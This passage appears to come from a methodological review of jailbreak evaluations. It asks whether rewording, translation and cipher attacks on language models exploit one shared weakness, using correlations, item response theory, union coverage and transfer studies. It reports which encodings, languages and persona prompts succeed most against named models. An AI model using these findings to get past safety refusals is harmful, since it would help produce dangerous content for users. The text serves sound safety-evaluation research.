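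*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small models on 300 requests in seven forms, including leetspeak and base64 but no paraphrases or translations. Base64 produced two harmful answers in 1,500 attempts, so at least three of the five models must have produced none, and the models can't be ranked on base64. Leetspeak produced harmful answers in 2.4% of attempts, which is little better for ranking them. Statisticians call this bunching of scores at the bottom of the scale a floor effect.

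Pooled success rates can also hide opposite changes in individual models. In the same study, adding emojis barely changed the overall rate, which went from 22.9% to 20.3%. But Mistral 7B's rate rose from 91% to 99%, while the rates of both Gemma models fell significantly. Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful answers in the study.

Some encodings that worked poorly on older models work better on newer ones. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) ran SORRY-Bench's rewritings on Qwen3.5-27B, after removing 37 base requests that overlapped with training data for another part of the study. The model answered 17.1% of the remaining base requests. It answered almost as many in Morse code (16.4%), followed by 10.4% in ASCII codes, 4.7% in the Caesar cipher and 0.5% in Atbash. For GPT-4o two years earlier, the Caesar cipher had been the most effective encoding and Morse code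 a distant third. If the order changes this much between models, an average over four encodings depends a good deal on which four the tester picks.

Results for the translated prompts in that study again varied by language. Tamil reached 34.7% and Malayalam 29.5%, while French (15.6%) and Chinese (16.9%) stayed close to the base rate. Barmina and colleagues also tested a sister model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had very similar overall results but answered 12.9% of the requests in the Caesar cipher, nearly three times the first model's rate. Two related models are too few to establish a correlation, but the gap suggests that vulnerability to a particular cipher can vary even when nearly everything else is alike.

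The newer table that comes closest to allowing the full calculation is in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. It covers ten models, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, and 13 attacks. Four of the attacks roughly correspond to the families: PAP rewords requests persuasively, MultiJail translates them, CipherChat puts them into a cipher, and Flip reorders the text. None is a pure surface transform. PAP, for example, adds reasons to comply. Their rank correlations are:

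| | MultiJail (translation) | CipherChat (cipher) | Flip (reordering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| MultiJail | | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| CipherChat | | | 0.12 |

For ten models, the threshold for a correlation is about 0.65, so only the 0.77 passes. That correlation is between persuasive rewording and reordered text, a pairing we would not expect from the attack families. CipherChat and Flip, the two attacks that disguise the letters of a request, have the lowest correlation. Results can also differ between attacks within one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the second most resistant of the ten to persuasive rewording, with a rate of 15%, but its rate of 42.5% under CipherChat was the third highest.

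All six correlations are positive, as expected if the attacks measure one weakness, but most of this apparent common factor is the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and the other models. That model had the lowest score on all four attacks, and a single model at the bottom of every list can raise every correlation. Without o1-mini, the correlation between PAP and MultiJail falls to 0.38, and CipherChat's correlations with PAP and MultiJail become slightly negative (−0.17 and −0.05). The correlation of 0.77 falls to 0.68, just below the threshold of 0.70 for nine models.

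Testing a wider range of attacks does not by itself solve the problem. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code and ran them on ten models with one judge. It reports that robustness differs sharply between models and that different models are vulnerable to different attacks. It sorts attacks by how they package a request, with categories for paraphrase and obfuscation but none for translation.

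Fang and colleagues' work shows why correlations should come from a single test set-up. When they reran the attacks under conditions matched to the original papers, the success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, and by up to 20. Scores collected from separate papers would contain that much disagreement even if the transforms did not really differ.

### Item response theory

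Larger groups of models are available for safety tests in general. Two studies from 2026 analysed them with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. A simple percentage treats all questions alike. Item response theory instead estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For AI safety, the test-takers are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a refusal usually counts as the correct answer. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is

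P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a* is how steeply that chance rises with ability near *b*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass 12%, 50% and 88% of the time.

Two transforms can differ in difficulty even if they test the same weakness. Suppose that models refuse 95% of slang requests and 60% of Tamil ones. Slang and Tamil could expose different weaknesses, or they could expose the same one, with Tamil requests being harder to refuse. If a single ability explains the results, models that fail easy items should also fail hard ones. If some models fail the easy items but pass the hard ones, and others do the opposite, the analysis needs more than one dimension.

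In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's ability separately on eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%, but only the three-factor version met the usual standards of fit. Three is a reasonable choice, although one variant of the standard test for the number of factors supported only two.

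The first factor is strictness in refusing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both belong to it, and their ability scores correlate at 0.89. A benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous also belongs to it, but with the opposite sign (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate partly because it readily refuses anything that looks suspicious, rather than because it is good at recognising harm.

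The second factor is truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to strictness. The third, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judges use string matching. Some of the agreement between them could therefore come from errors the judges share, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method rather than the models.

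HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which use different lists of requests and different judges, correlated at 0.89. In the older table, paraphrased and translated versions of a single list correlated at 0.88. The comparison is rough because the measures and models differ, but it strengthens the case that the 0.88 mostly reflects each model's general strictness. Any two reasonable sets of harmful requests might agree about as much.

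Stewart and colleagues, whose audit found more than one dimension in HarmBench, analysed that benchmark's results for 81 models on 398 requests. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted the statistical models to the rest, and scored each one's predictions of the hidden results by log-loss. Log-loss penalises confident wrong predictions, and a lower score is better.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
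|---|---|
| One dimension, standard version | 0.470 |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 |
| Three dimensions, one per type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, one per type of harm | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 means that the best one-dimensional version typically gave a probability of about 72% to what actually happened. The three-dimensional version gave about 77% with fewer estimated quantities, a real but modest improvement. Adding a third setting for each item to the one-dimensional version closes most of the gap between the first and third rows, so a study that tested only the standard one-dimensional version would have exaggerated the case for several dimensions.

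Neither study treats surface transforms as separate measures, so their evidence about the transforms is only indirect. The eight-benchmark study used SORRY-Bench without its 20 rewritings. The three dimensions in the HarmBench audit are direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which differ in what they ask for as well as how they ask.

A weakness can have more dimensions in plain English than across transforms, or fewer. Every transform in SORRY-Bench uses the same 440 requests, so if refusing fraud and refusing hate speech were separate abilities, each transform's score would contain the same mixture of the two, and the scores could still be perfectly correlated. Conversely, one dimension could be enough for plain requests while Tamil and Morse code each added a weakness that no plain request reveals.

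### Related models and common causes

The threshold of 0.74 assumes eight unrelated models, but some of the eight in SORRY-Bench are related. Two are versions of Llama 3. OpenChat's developers built it on Mistral 7B, and the two score within seven points of each other in every column of the table. Dropping OpenChat and Mistral lowers the correlation between paraphrases and the easy translations to 0.77. The drop is small, but with six models the threshold rises to about 0.89, so the one reliable result in the table depends on including these two related models.

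Developers can also create such resemblances. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, using a single score to estimate each model's refusal ability. On a few HarmBench requests, models with the same score still behaved differently depending on which company had made them. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. This suggests that the differences came mostly from relying on a single score, though it does not rule out real differences between the companies. With 50 models from five companies, a strong correlation between two transforms could in principle reflect only five decisions about safety training.

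General capability is another possible common cause. Suppose two transforms correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at −0.7 with a test of general ability, so that abler models give fewer harmful answers under both. The correlation that remains between models of equal ability is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.22.

Controlling for ability removes nearly two-thirds of the original agreement. More capable models may be better at recognising a harmful request in any form, in which case controlling for ability removes the shared weakness from the comparison. Alternatively, more capable models may come from developers who do more to fix each weakness separately, in which case the original correlation of 0.6 was never evidence of a single weakness. Both explanations predict the same correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right.

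Scores can also diverge because only some of the models are capable enough to read a cipher. In the 2024 table, GPT-4o was the only one of the eight models to score well above zero on encodings. This probably doesn't mean that its refusal training was the worst, since the other models may have been unable to read the encoded prompts.

The choice of judge can also produce or destroy a correlation. Nguyen and colleagues compared two judges, and the low-resource attack's success rate was near 100% under one and near zero under the other. Neither result leaves much variation between models to correlate.

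Testing more models would make the estimate more precise. A correlation of zero across 100 unrelated models would rule out true values beyond about ±0.2, whereas the same result from eight models would rule out almost nothing. The test would need pure paraphrases, translations and encodings of the same requests, and models from several developers that can read all of them. It would also need to measure each model's ability and how often it refuses harmless requests. Even then, a strong correlation could reflect developers' effort. A weak correlation would be more informative, provided the scores were reliable and the models could read the text, because it would be hard to reconcile with a single weakness that affected every transform about equally.

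## Do the transforms succeed on the same requests, and do they carry over between models?

Two transforms can have the same attack success rate on a model and still succeed on different requests. If slang and French each get answers to 30 of 100 base requests, those may be the same 30 or two sets that don't overlap. A single weakness should produce a lot of overlap, though chance also affects how much. A tester can't calculate the overlap from success rates alone and needs the results for each request.

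### Union coverage and its limits

Union coverage is the share of base requests that the model answers under at least one of the tested transforms. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal proposed it in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) for variants of a single attack, but the calculation is the same for different transforms. Union coverage is at least the highest individual success rate and at most the sum of the success rates, or 100% if the sum is larger.

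Between these limits lies a useful reference point. If the successes are independent, knowing that a request succeeded under one transform does not help predict whether it succeeds under another. Union coverage for three transforms with success rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

For three transforms that each succeed on 30% of requests, the possibilities are:

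| How the successes relate | Union coverage |
|---|---|
| Nested: the same requests succeed every time | 30% |
| Independent | 66% |
| Disjoint: no request succeeds twice | 90% |

Union coverage rises with the number of transforms, just as a success rate rises with the number of attempts, so it is hard to compare between tests of different sizes. Judging errors also accumulate. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly marks 3% of its replies as compliant, independently each time, about 67% of the requests would have at least one false success after 36 transforms.

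### Three persuasion templates

Maple and colleagues measured union coverage on 100 HarmBench requests using PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes an attack prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt over several rounds. Each of three templates tells the attacking model to use a different strategy, either role play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. None of these strategies is a pure surface transform, but they show how to interpret this kind of overlap.

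The table compares the measured union coverage with the figure that independence predicts and with the two limits.

| Model and number of rounds | Lower limit (best template) | Independent | Measured | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 round | 24% | 49% | 48% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 rounds | 47% | 79% | 75% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 rounds | 69% | 93% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 35% | 68% | 66% | 94% |
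| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 rounds | 61% | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 rounds | 75% | 96% | 93% | 100% |

The first row is based on success rates of 19% for role play, 17% for the logical argument and 24% for the appeal to authority. By the third round, these rates rise to 53%, 55% and 69%.

In every row, the measured rate is well above the best template's rate and slightly below the independent rate. Maple and colleagues call the templates complementary, since each succeeds on some requests where another fails. After three rounds on Mistral, at least one template had got an answer to 88 requests, and a tester who used only the best template would have missed 19 of them.

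After three rounds, 12 of the 100 requests had resisted every template on Mistral, compared with the six or seven expected if the outcomes were independent. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so some requests were probably harder than others regardless of the template.

### How chance makes successes look independent

A single weakness can produce results this close to independence if the outcome of each attempt is partly random, so these results don't show that the three templates exploit different weaknesses. Suppose every request has a 30% chance of success on each attempt. With three attempts per request, a tester will succeed at least once on about 66% of the requests, whether they use three different templates or the same one three times. Maple and colleagues did not repeat a single template for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the extra coverage came from changing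 the template and how much from trying again.

Chance plays a large part in such results. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that randomly changes a request, such as by scrambling letters or altering capitalisation, until one version succeeds. They then sent each successful text prompt to the same model 100 more times. On average, the model gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

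Some of this randomness arises because a model usually draws each word from several likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary, and at temperature zero the model nearly always takes the most likely word. When Hughes and colleagues reran the text attack at that setting, its success rate fell by less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack still worked on every model, because small changes to the text were enough to alter the outcome.

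With 500 attempts per request, the altered versions succeeded on between 24% and 68% of requests on three leading models of the time, at least 3.5 times the rate for resending the original text. Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the changes that worked and the subject of the request.

Two slang versions of the same list might therefore succeed on partly different requests. The overlap between them is a better baseline than perfect overlap. To find out whether slang and French exploit different weaknesses, a tester should check whether the successes of a slang version and a French version overlap less than those of two slang versions.

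### Shared difficulty without much overlap

Hughes and colleagues also measured how hard each of 159 HarmBench requests was by counting how many altered versions they had to try before one succeeded, up to a limit of 10,000. People reviewed the replies that the automated judge had flagged, which is important because so many attempts give the judge many chances to be wrong.

The requests' order of difficulty was similar for most pairs of models, with Spearman correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The exception was a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breaking", a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Its correlations with the other models were between 0.3 and 0.5. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this defence protects the model differently from ordinary refusal training.

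A shared order of difficulty is compatible with the small overlap between Maple and colleagues' templates. For example, in a set of 100 requests, 50 could have a 40% chance of success on each attempt and the other 50 a 10% chance. If these chances are the same for every transform, the same requests are harder for all of them.

Each transform succeeds on about 25 requests. A second transform would succeed on only eight or nine of those 25, because each transform fails more often than it succeeds even on the easier requests. The correlation between the two sets of results would be 0.12. At least one of three transforms would succeed on about 53% of the requests, close to the 58% expected if their results were independent. A tester who made one attempt per request would see little sign that the same requests are harder for every transform, but many attempts per request would make this clear.

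If the same requests are easier for every transform, and chance affects each attempt separately, the expected union coverage is at or below the independent figure. Coverage clearly above that figure would mean that some transforms tend to succeed where others fail, which would be good evidence of separate weaknesses. None of the six measurements in the PAIR table is above it.

That does not establish a single weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some base requests are hardly harmful and need no attack. Those requests will usually succeed in both slang and French. Developers may also train models most heavily against the most serious requests in each language, which would give separate weaknesses the same ranking of requests by difficulty.

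The correlations from Hughes and colleagues are also limited because they compare different models under one kind of attack, which changes only characters. They do not show that requests which are hard to get answered in slang are also hard to get answered in Tamil or Morse code. To find out, a tester would have to try each request many times under each transform on the same model. After removing requests that the model answers in plain English, the tester could estimate each request's chance of success and correlate those estimates across transforms.

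### Variants of one cipher

In their other experiment, Maple and colleagues tested an attack that teaches the model a made-up letter code through examples in the prompt. They tried 36 variants, changing how many letters the code left unchanged and how many examples the model saw. On Mistral-7B, the average variant succeeded on 16% of requests and the best on 81%. For every request, at least one of the 36 variants succeeded.

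The 100% figure is of limited use. The variant that reached 81% left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not in code. The prompt still contained the lesson and its examples, which may have helped the attack, but the result does not measure how the model handles a cipher. Six of the 36 variants left every letter unchanged, and these alone covered 95% of the requests. If those six had succeeded independently of one another, they would have covered 99.9%, so the combined result for all 36 could reveal almost nothing about overlap.

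The six variants that changed eight letters of the alphabet and left the other 18 unchanged are a better test. They differed in the number of examples.

| Model | Best variant | Independent | Measured union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 30% | 16% |

For the six cipher variants, union coverage is well below the independent figure on every model, and on Mistral and Llama the gap is much wider than for the persuasion templates. Variants of the same cipher should overlap, because a request that is easy to read or mild in content should have an advantage under all six. Even so, the best variant missed many of the requests that succeeded at least once, including half of them on Llama.

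These results don't establish that the persuasion templates exploit more varied weaknesses than the cipher variants do. PAIR writes a new prompt on every run, and this added source of chance would move its results towards independence even if the weaknesses were no more varied. The two attacks also have very different success rates.

Some of Mistral's results are also odd. Codes that changed at least half of the alphabet succeeded on 15% to 28% of requests with a single example, but on 2% or less with two or more, even though more examples should make a code easier to learn. Maple and colleagues take the pattern to mean that some requests are vulnerable only under particular combinations of settings. Alternatively, the judge may have flagged replies that did not really answer the coded request, and these errors would count towards the union coverage of 100%.

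### Prompts that carry over between models

An attack prompt transfers if it works on one model and also on another. Transfer is closely related to shared difficulty, but it concerns the whole prompt, including the transform. If encoded prompts transfer less often than reworded ones, the weakness that encoded prompts exploit may be more specific to each model.

In the largest comparison, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), Angell, Brinkmann and He studied 33 attacks on 20 models with downloadable weights. They found in a qualitative analysis that persona-style prompts transferred far more often than cipher prompts. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit ways of representing text that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

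The first version of the study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Applying 33 attacks to 313 base requests gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge using the StrongREJECT rubric scored the answers from 0 to 1.

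Ten answers per prompt is more than most studies collect. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum, so a test with a single answer could have recorded the prompt as a complete failure or a complete success. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers were far too few to catch rare harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by testing how well a prompt's average over ten scores on one model predicted its success on a second. A prompt succeeded if the best of the second model's ten answers scored at least 0.5. They measured the quality of the prediction as the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model had a higher average on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

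They then compared transfer with how similarly the two models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly to it, then measured how closely the two models' lists matched. Pairs with very similar representations never had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

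An experiment by Angell and colleagues supported a causal link between how similar two models' representations are and how well attacks transfer between them. In three pairs of models, they trained one model to imitate the other's replies to harmless requests and to reproduce its own earlier refusals of harmful ones. None of the training replies came from an attack. The two models' representations became more similar, and attacks on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This suggests that some vulnerabilities depend on how models represent text in general, not just on gaps in their refusal training, though three pairs are a small sample.

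These measurements combine all 33 attacks, so they don't show whether a paraphrase and a cipher exploit the same weakness. Transfer would look strong if some attacks were more effective on every model, or if some requests were easier to get answered on every model. The contrast between personas and ciphers is more relevant, but its interpretation depends on what the categories contain and how often each attack succeeds.

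Angell classifies prompts with the vowels removed as ciphers, and appeals to authority or to an educational purpose as persona attacks. The persona category therefore includes persuasion, and a plain rewording into slang could transfer more or less often than the persona prompts do.

Ciphers may also transfer poorly because some models cannot read them. In Angell's example, a request for malware, written without vowels, got a reply about SSH, an ordinary tool for logging in to another computer. The model understood that the request was about controlling a computer but missed the harmful part. A cipher prompt can transfer only if both models understand it, and the models in the study vary greatly in size.

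Natural-language attacks do not always transfer either. Angell said that a well-known prompt, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, worked extremely well on somewhere between three and six of the 20 models but was not very strong against the others. He also thought that different attacks might work through different mechanisms, a more cautious view than attributing them all to shared representations.

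### An apparent conflict over encodings

An earlier study seems to conflict with this. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) measured how strongly attack success correlated between seven models. The average correlation was 0.43, but it was 0.72 for encodings, including base64 and leetspeak, and only 0.28 for "structural" attacks. These figures suggest that encodings exploit a weakness that many models share.

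The two studies' findings differ partly because they compare encodings with different kinds of attack. Sarabamoun compares them with structural attacks, which reorder characters, break words into fragments or use unusual spaces. That study did not test any persona prompts. Angell and colleagues compare ciphers with attacks in natural language. Encodings could transfer better than scrambled words but worse than personas.

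The studies also measure different quantities. A transfer rate depends on how often an attack succeeds overall, while a correlation removes much of that effect. If an attack has the same success rate *p* on two models and the results for individual prompts have a correlation of *r*, then the share of successes on one model that also succeed on the other is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

If a persona attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and its results on them have a correlation of 0.2, its transfer rate is 60%. If a cipher succeeds only 5% of the time on each, with a correlation of 0.5, its transfer rate is about 53%. The persona transfers more often even though the cipher's results are more strongly correlated. This could matter for Angell and colleagues' finding, because Angell described persona attacks as the most successful type they saw.

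Overall success rates do not explain the contrast within Sarabamoun's study, since encodings succeeded 66% of the time and structural attacks 65%, averaged over the seven models. But the contrast is still open to doubt because the study used only ten base prompts and four of the seven models belonged to the DeepSeek-R1 family. Sarabamoun also does not say whether the correlations compare results by request, by individual prompt or by type of encoding. If they compare types, a high correlation could just mean that the same encodings work best on most models.

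The scoring is a bigger concern. It relied mainly on automatic checks such as keyword matching, with manual review of borderline cases. By this measure, encodings succeeded 90% of the time on Mistral 7B, and base64 succeeded 64% of the time across all seven models. But the encodings in SORRY-Bench almost never worked on a Mistral model of the same size, and base64 almost never worked in Maddula's study.

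These studies used different encodings, requests and model versions, so some difference in their results is expected. But a gap this large suggests that many of Sarabamoun's successes were replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help. If several models misread the same encoded prompts and a keyword judge counted their replies as successes, those errors would raise the correlation between models.

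The two findings therefore do not really conflict, but Angell and colleagues provide stronger evidence about transfer because they used far more prompts, repeated each one and judged the content of the answers. Their result fits the idea that ciphers and natural-language attacks succeed or fail for different reasons, but differences in the models' reading ability could produce much the same pattern. The correlation of 0.72 is weak evidence that encodings share a weakness across models, because it may largely reflect how the study scored the replies.

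## How the ability to read the transformed text distorts the scores

Scores on encoded prompts, and on prompts translated into languages a model knows poorly, depend on both how well the model reads a request and how often it refuses the requests it can read. Paraphrases are in ordinary English, which current chatbots read well, so scores on paraphrases mostly reflect refusal.

### Misread requests

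*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and seven African languages, with human translators correcting the prompts. Its judge marked a reply as "jailbroken" if it did what the harmful request asked, "refused" if it declined, and "deflected" if it did neither, typically because the model seemed not to have understood. Leaving out the deflected replies gives a rough conditional success rate, the attack success rate only where the model can be shown to understand the request. The figures below are rounded percentages.

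| Model | Success, English | Success, African languages | Deflected, African languages | Conditional success, English | Conditional success, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 38 | 44 | 41 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 24 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 33 | 24 | 15 | 43 |
| Grok-4 | 23 | 9 | 12 | 24 | 10 |

GPT-3.5's poor comprehension of the African languages hid a large weakness in refusal. It deflected 44% of the prompts in those languages and complied with about two-thirds of the rest, yet the ordinary attack success rates were about the same as in English.

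Comprehension doesn't explain everything in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 was safer than Grok-4 in English but much less safe in the African languages, and this reversal is just as clear in the conditional rates. If reading ability caused the reversal, the correction should have removed most of it. Across eight proprietary models, the rank correlation between English and African-language scores rises only from 0.57 to 0.67 after the correction, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

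The correction is crude, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it could surely read, so some deflections are evasions rather than failures to understand. Some prompts were also adapted to African settings, and the judge's ratings matched people's less often in the lower-resource languages.

Other scoring rules count misreadings as successes. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) treats any reply that its judge does not classify as a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, translation into Yoruba, Zulu or Scottish Gaelic succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B at least 97% of the time. The study filtered out incoherent replies by checking their language, characters and length, but a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass that filter. Such answers may be common. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025)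 found that a group of larger models properly understood only 45% of text instructions in Welsh and Tamil.

Reading the replies by hand gave a different result in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), which covered seven commercial models and four African languages. The language of a single translated prompt clearly affected the mixture of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies, but had no statistically detectable effect on the harmful share alone (*p* = 0.089). With only 47 base requests, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

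Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations, in which attacks succeeded more often when the machine translation was better (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). When native speakers took over the conversations, the rate of harmful replies rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translation, but much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies, because the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate.

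### What ciphers cost more capable models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* contains the most detailed measurements of comprehension under attack. Anthropic researchers applied 28 attacks, 19 of which use ciphers, to five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions and checked how many answers were still correct. The questions were harmless, so a wrong answer usually meant that the attack had made the question harder to read or reason about. Because the best way to prompt a model varies, the researchers tried ten prompting strategies for each combination and kept the highest accuracy.

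Their main measure is relative loss:

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a relative loss of 25%. Averaging the published figures over the five sets gives these percentages:

| Claude model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 33.1 |
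| Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 51.9 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6 | 76.5 | 7.7 |

Even the last figure mostly reflects one set of long laboratory questions, CloningScenarios, on which Opus 4.6 lost 24.5% of its accuracy. A typical attack added nearly 16,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) to each of those questions. On the other four sets, the average loss was about 3.5%.

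Decoding seems to explain much of the trend. In an audit of three models' transcripts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, success at decoding correlated at 0.793 with precision on the task. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. More capable models are also better at science, so the correlation doesn't prove that decoding caused the whole difference. But the performance loss from role play and inserted instructions, which mostly leave the question readable, fell to single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards, while the loss from complex ciphers fell more gradually.

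The ciphers also varied greatly in difficulty. The more capable models read leetspeak, base64 and Morse code almost as well as plain text, but a few elaborate ciphers remained hard for all of them. An average over "encodings" can therefore combine a transform that a model reads perfectly with one it can barely read.

These results are a limited measure of comprehension. All the models came from one developer. In the two-step prompting strategies, the answer options were in plain text, so a model that could not decode a question could still make an informed guess. The study also does not show how often a model would refuse a harmful request in the same cipher.

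### The quality of the answers

A model may read a request and agree to answer it but still answer badly, possibly because of the effort of decoding. The Anthropic results contain signs of this. On average, models lost 21.8% of their score on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary trial on longer biology tasks with tools, nine of the attacks lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

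In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of models' answers separately from their willingness to answer. Harmful answers are hard to grade for correctness, so they instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to try to overcome the refusals. They measured accuracy only on the questions a model answered and compared it with the original model's accuracy. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that was lost.

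The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks with similar success rates. Showing Llama 3.1 70B many examples of compliant dialogue reduced its accuracy very little, while a translation attack reduced it by more than 40% on the hardest competition mathematics. The largest loss, up to 91% on school mathematics, came from PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt.

The PAIR result is some evidence that rewording can impair comprehension, but PAIR also adds fictional scenarios and emotional appeals and can change the question itself. The model may have understood its prompt perfectly and answered a different question. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor the Anthropic researchers tested a plain rewording into slang or a question. The main reason to treat paraphrases as easy to read is therefore that they are ordinary English, and a tester should still check that the rewording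 kept the meaning.

The two studies also differ on whether the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable. Nikolić and colleagues found that it was about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B and 70B versions. But they tested no ciphers, which made up two-thirds of the Anthropic attacks. This may explain part of the difference, because a larger model can learn to decode base64 but can't recover a detail that a rewriter has deleted. The Llama models were also older and all from one generation, so the difference may partly reflect later progress.

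Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) describe a general "willingness-capabilities trade-off" in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, in which attacks that make models more compliant tend to make their answers worse. They trained models to comply with particular kinds of attack and gave the replies a combined score for refusal and usefulness. Only attacks that set helpfulness against refusal came consistently close to the maximum score. Attacks that asked for answers in a cipher or a low-resource language did not. Less useful answers could explain the shortfall, but the combined score doesn't show how much of it came from remaining refusals.

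### A control with harmless questions

To separate comprehension from refusal, a tester can put harmless questions through the same transform as the harmful requests:

1. Choose harmless questions with known answers that resemble the base requests in length and vocabulary.
2. Ask them in plain English and record the accuracy.
3. Apply the transform, along with any instructions that accompany it in the attack, and record the accuracy again.
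4. Divide the accuracy on the transformed questions by the accuracy in plain English to estimate comprehension.
5. Divide the attack success rate by this estimate to get the conditional success rate.

The last step assumes that a model never gives a harmful answer to a request it has not understood, and that it understands harmful and harmless text equally well.

Suppose two models face the same cipher. All the numbers here are invented, and the questions are open-ended, so guessing rarely helps.

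| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions correct, plain English | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless questions correct, in cipher | 27% | 76% |
| Estimated comprehension | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Attack success rate, in cipher | 12% | 19% |
| Conditional success rate | 40% | 20% |

Model A looks safer on the ordinary score, but it complies with twice as large a share of the harmful requests it can read.

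Dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If the tester asked 100 harmless questions, model A's true accuracy in cipher could plausibly lie between 19% and 36%, which would put its conditional success rate between about 30% and 57%. When comprehension is close to zero, the test can't provide a useful estimate.

Multiple-choice questions need a further correction for guessing, because a model that understood nothing would still get about 25% of four-option questions right. If accuracy falls from 85% to 40%, comprehension is better estimated as (40 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 0.25, than as 40 / 85, or 0.47.

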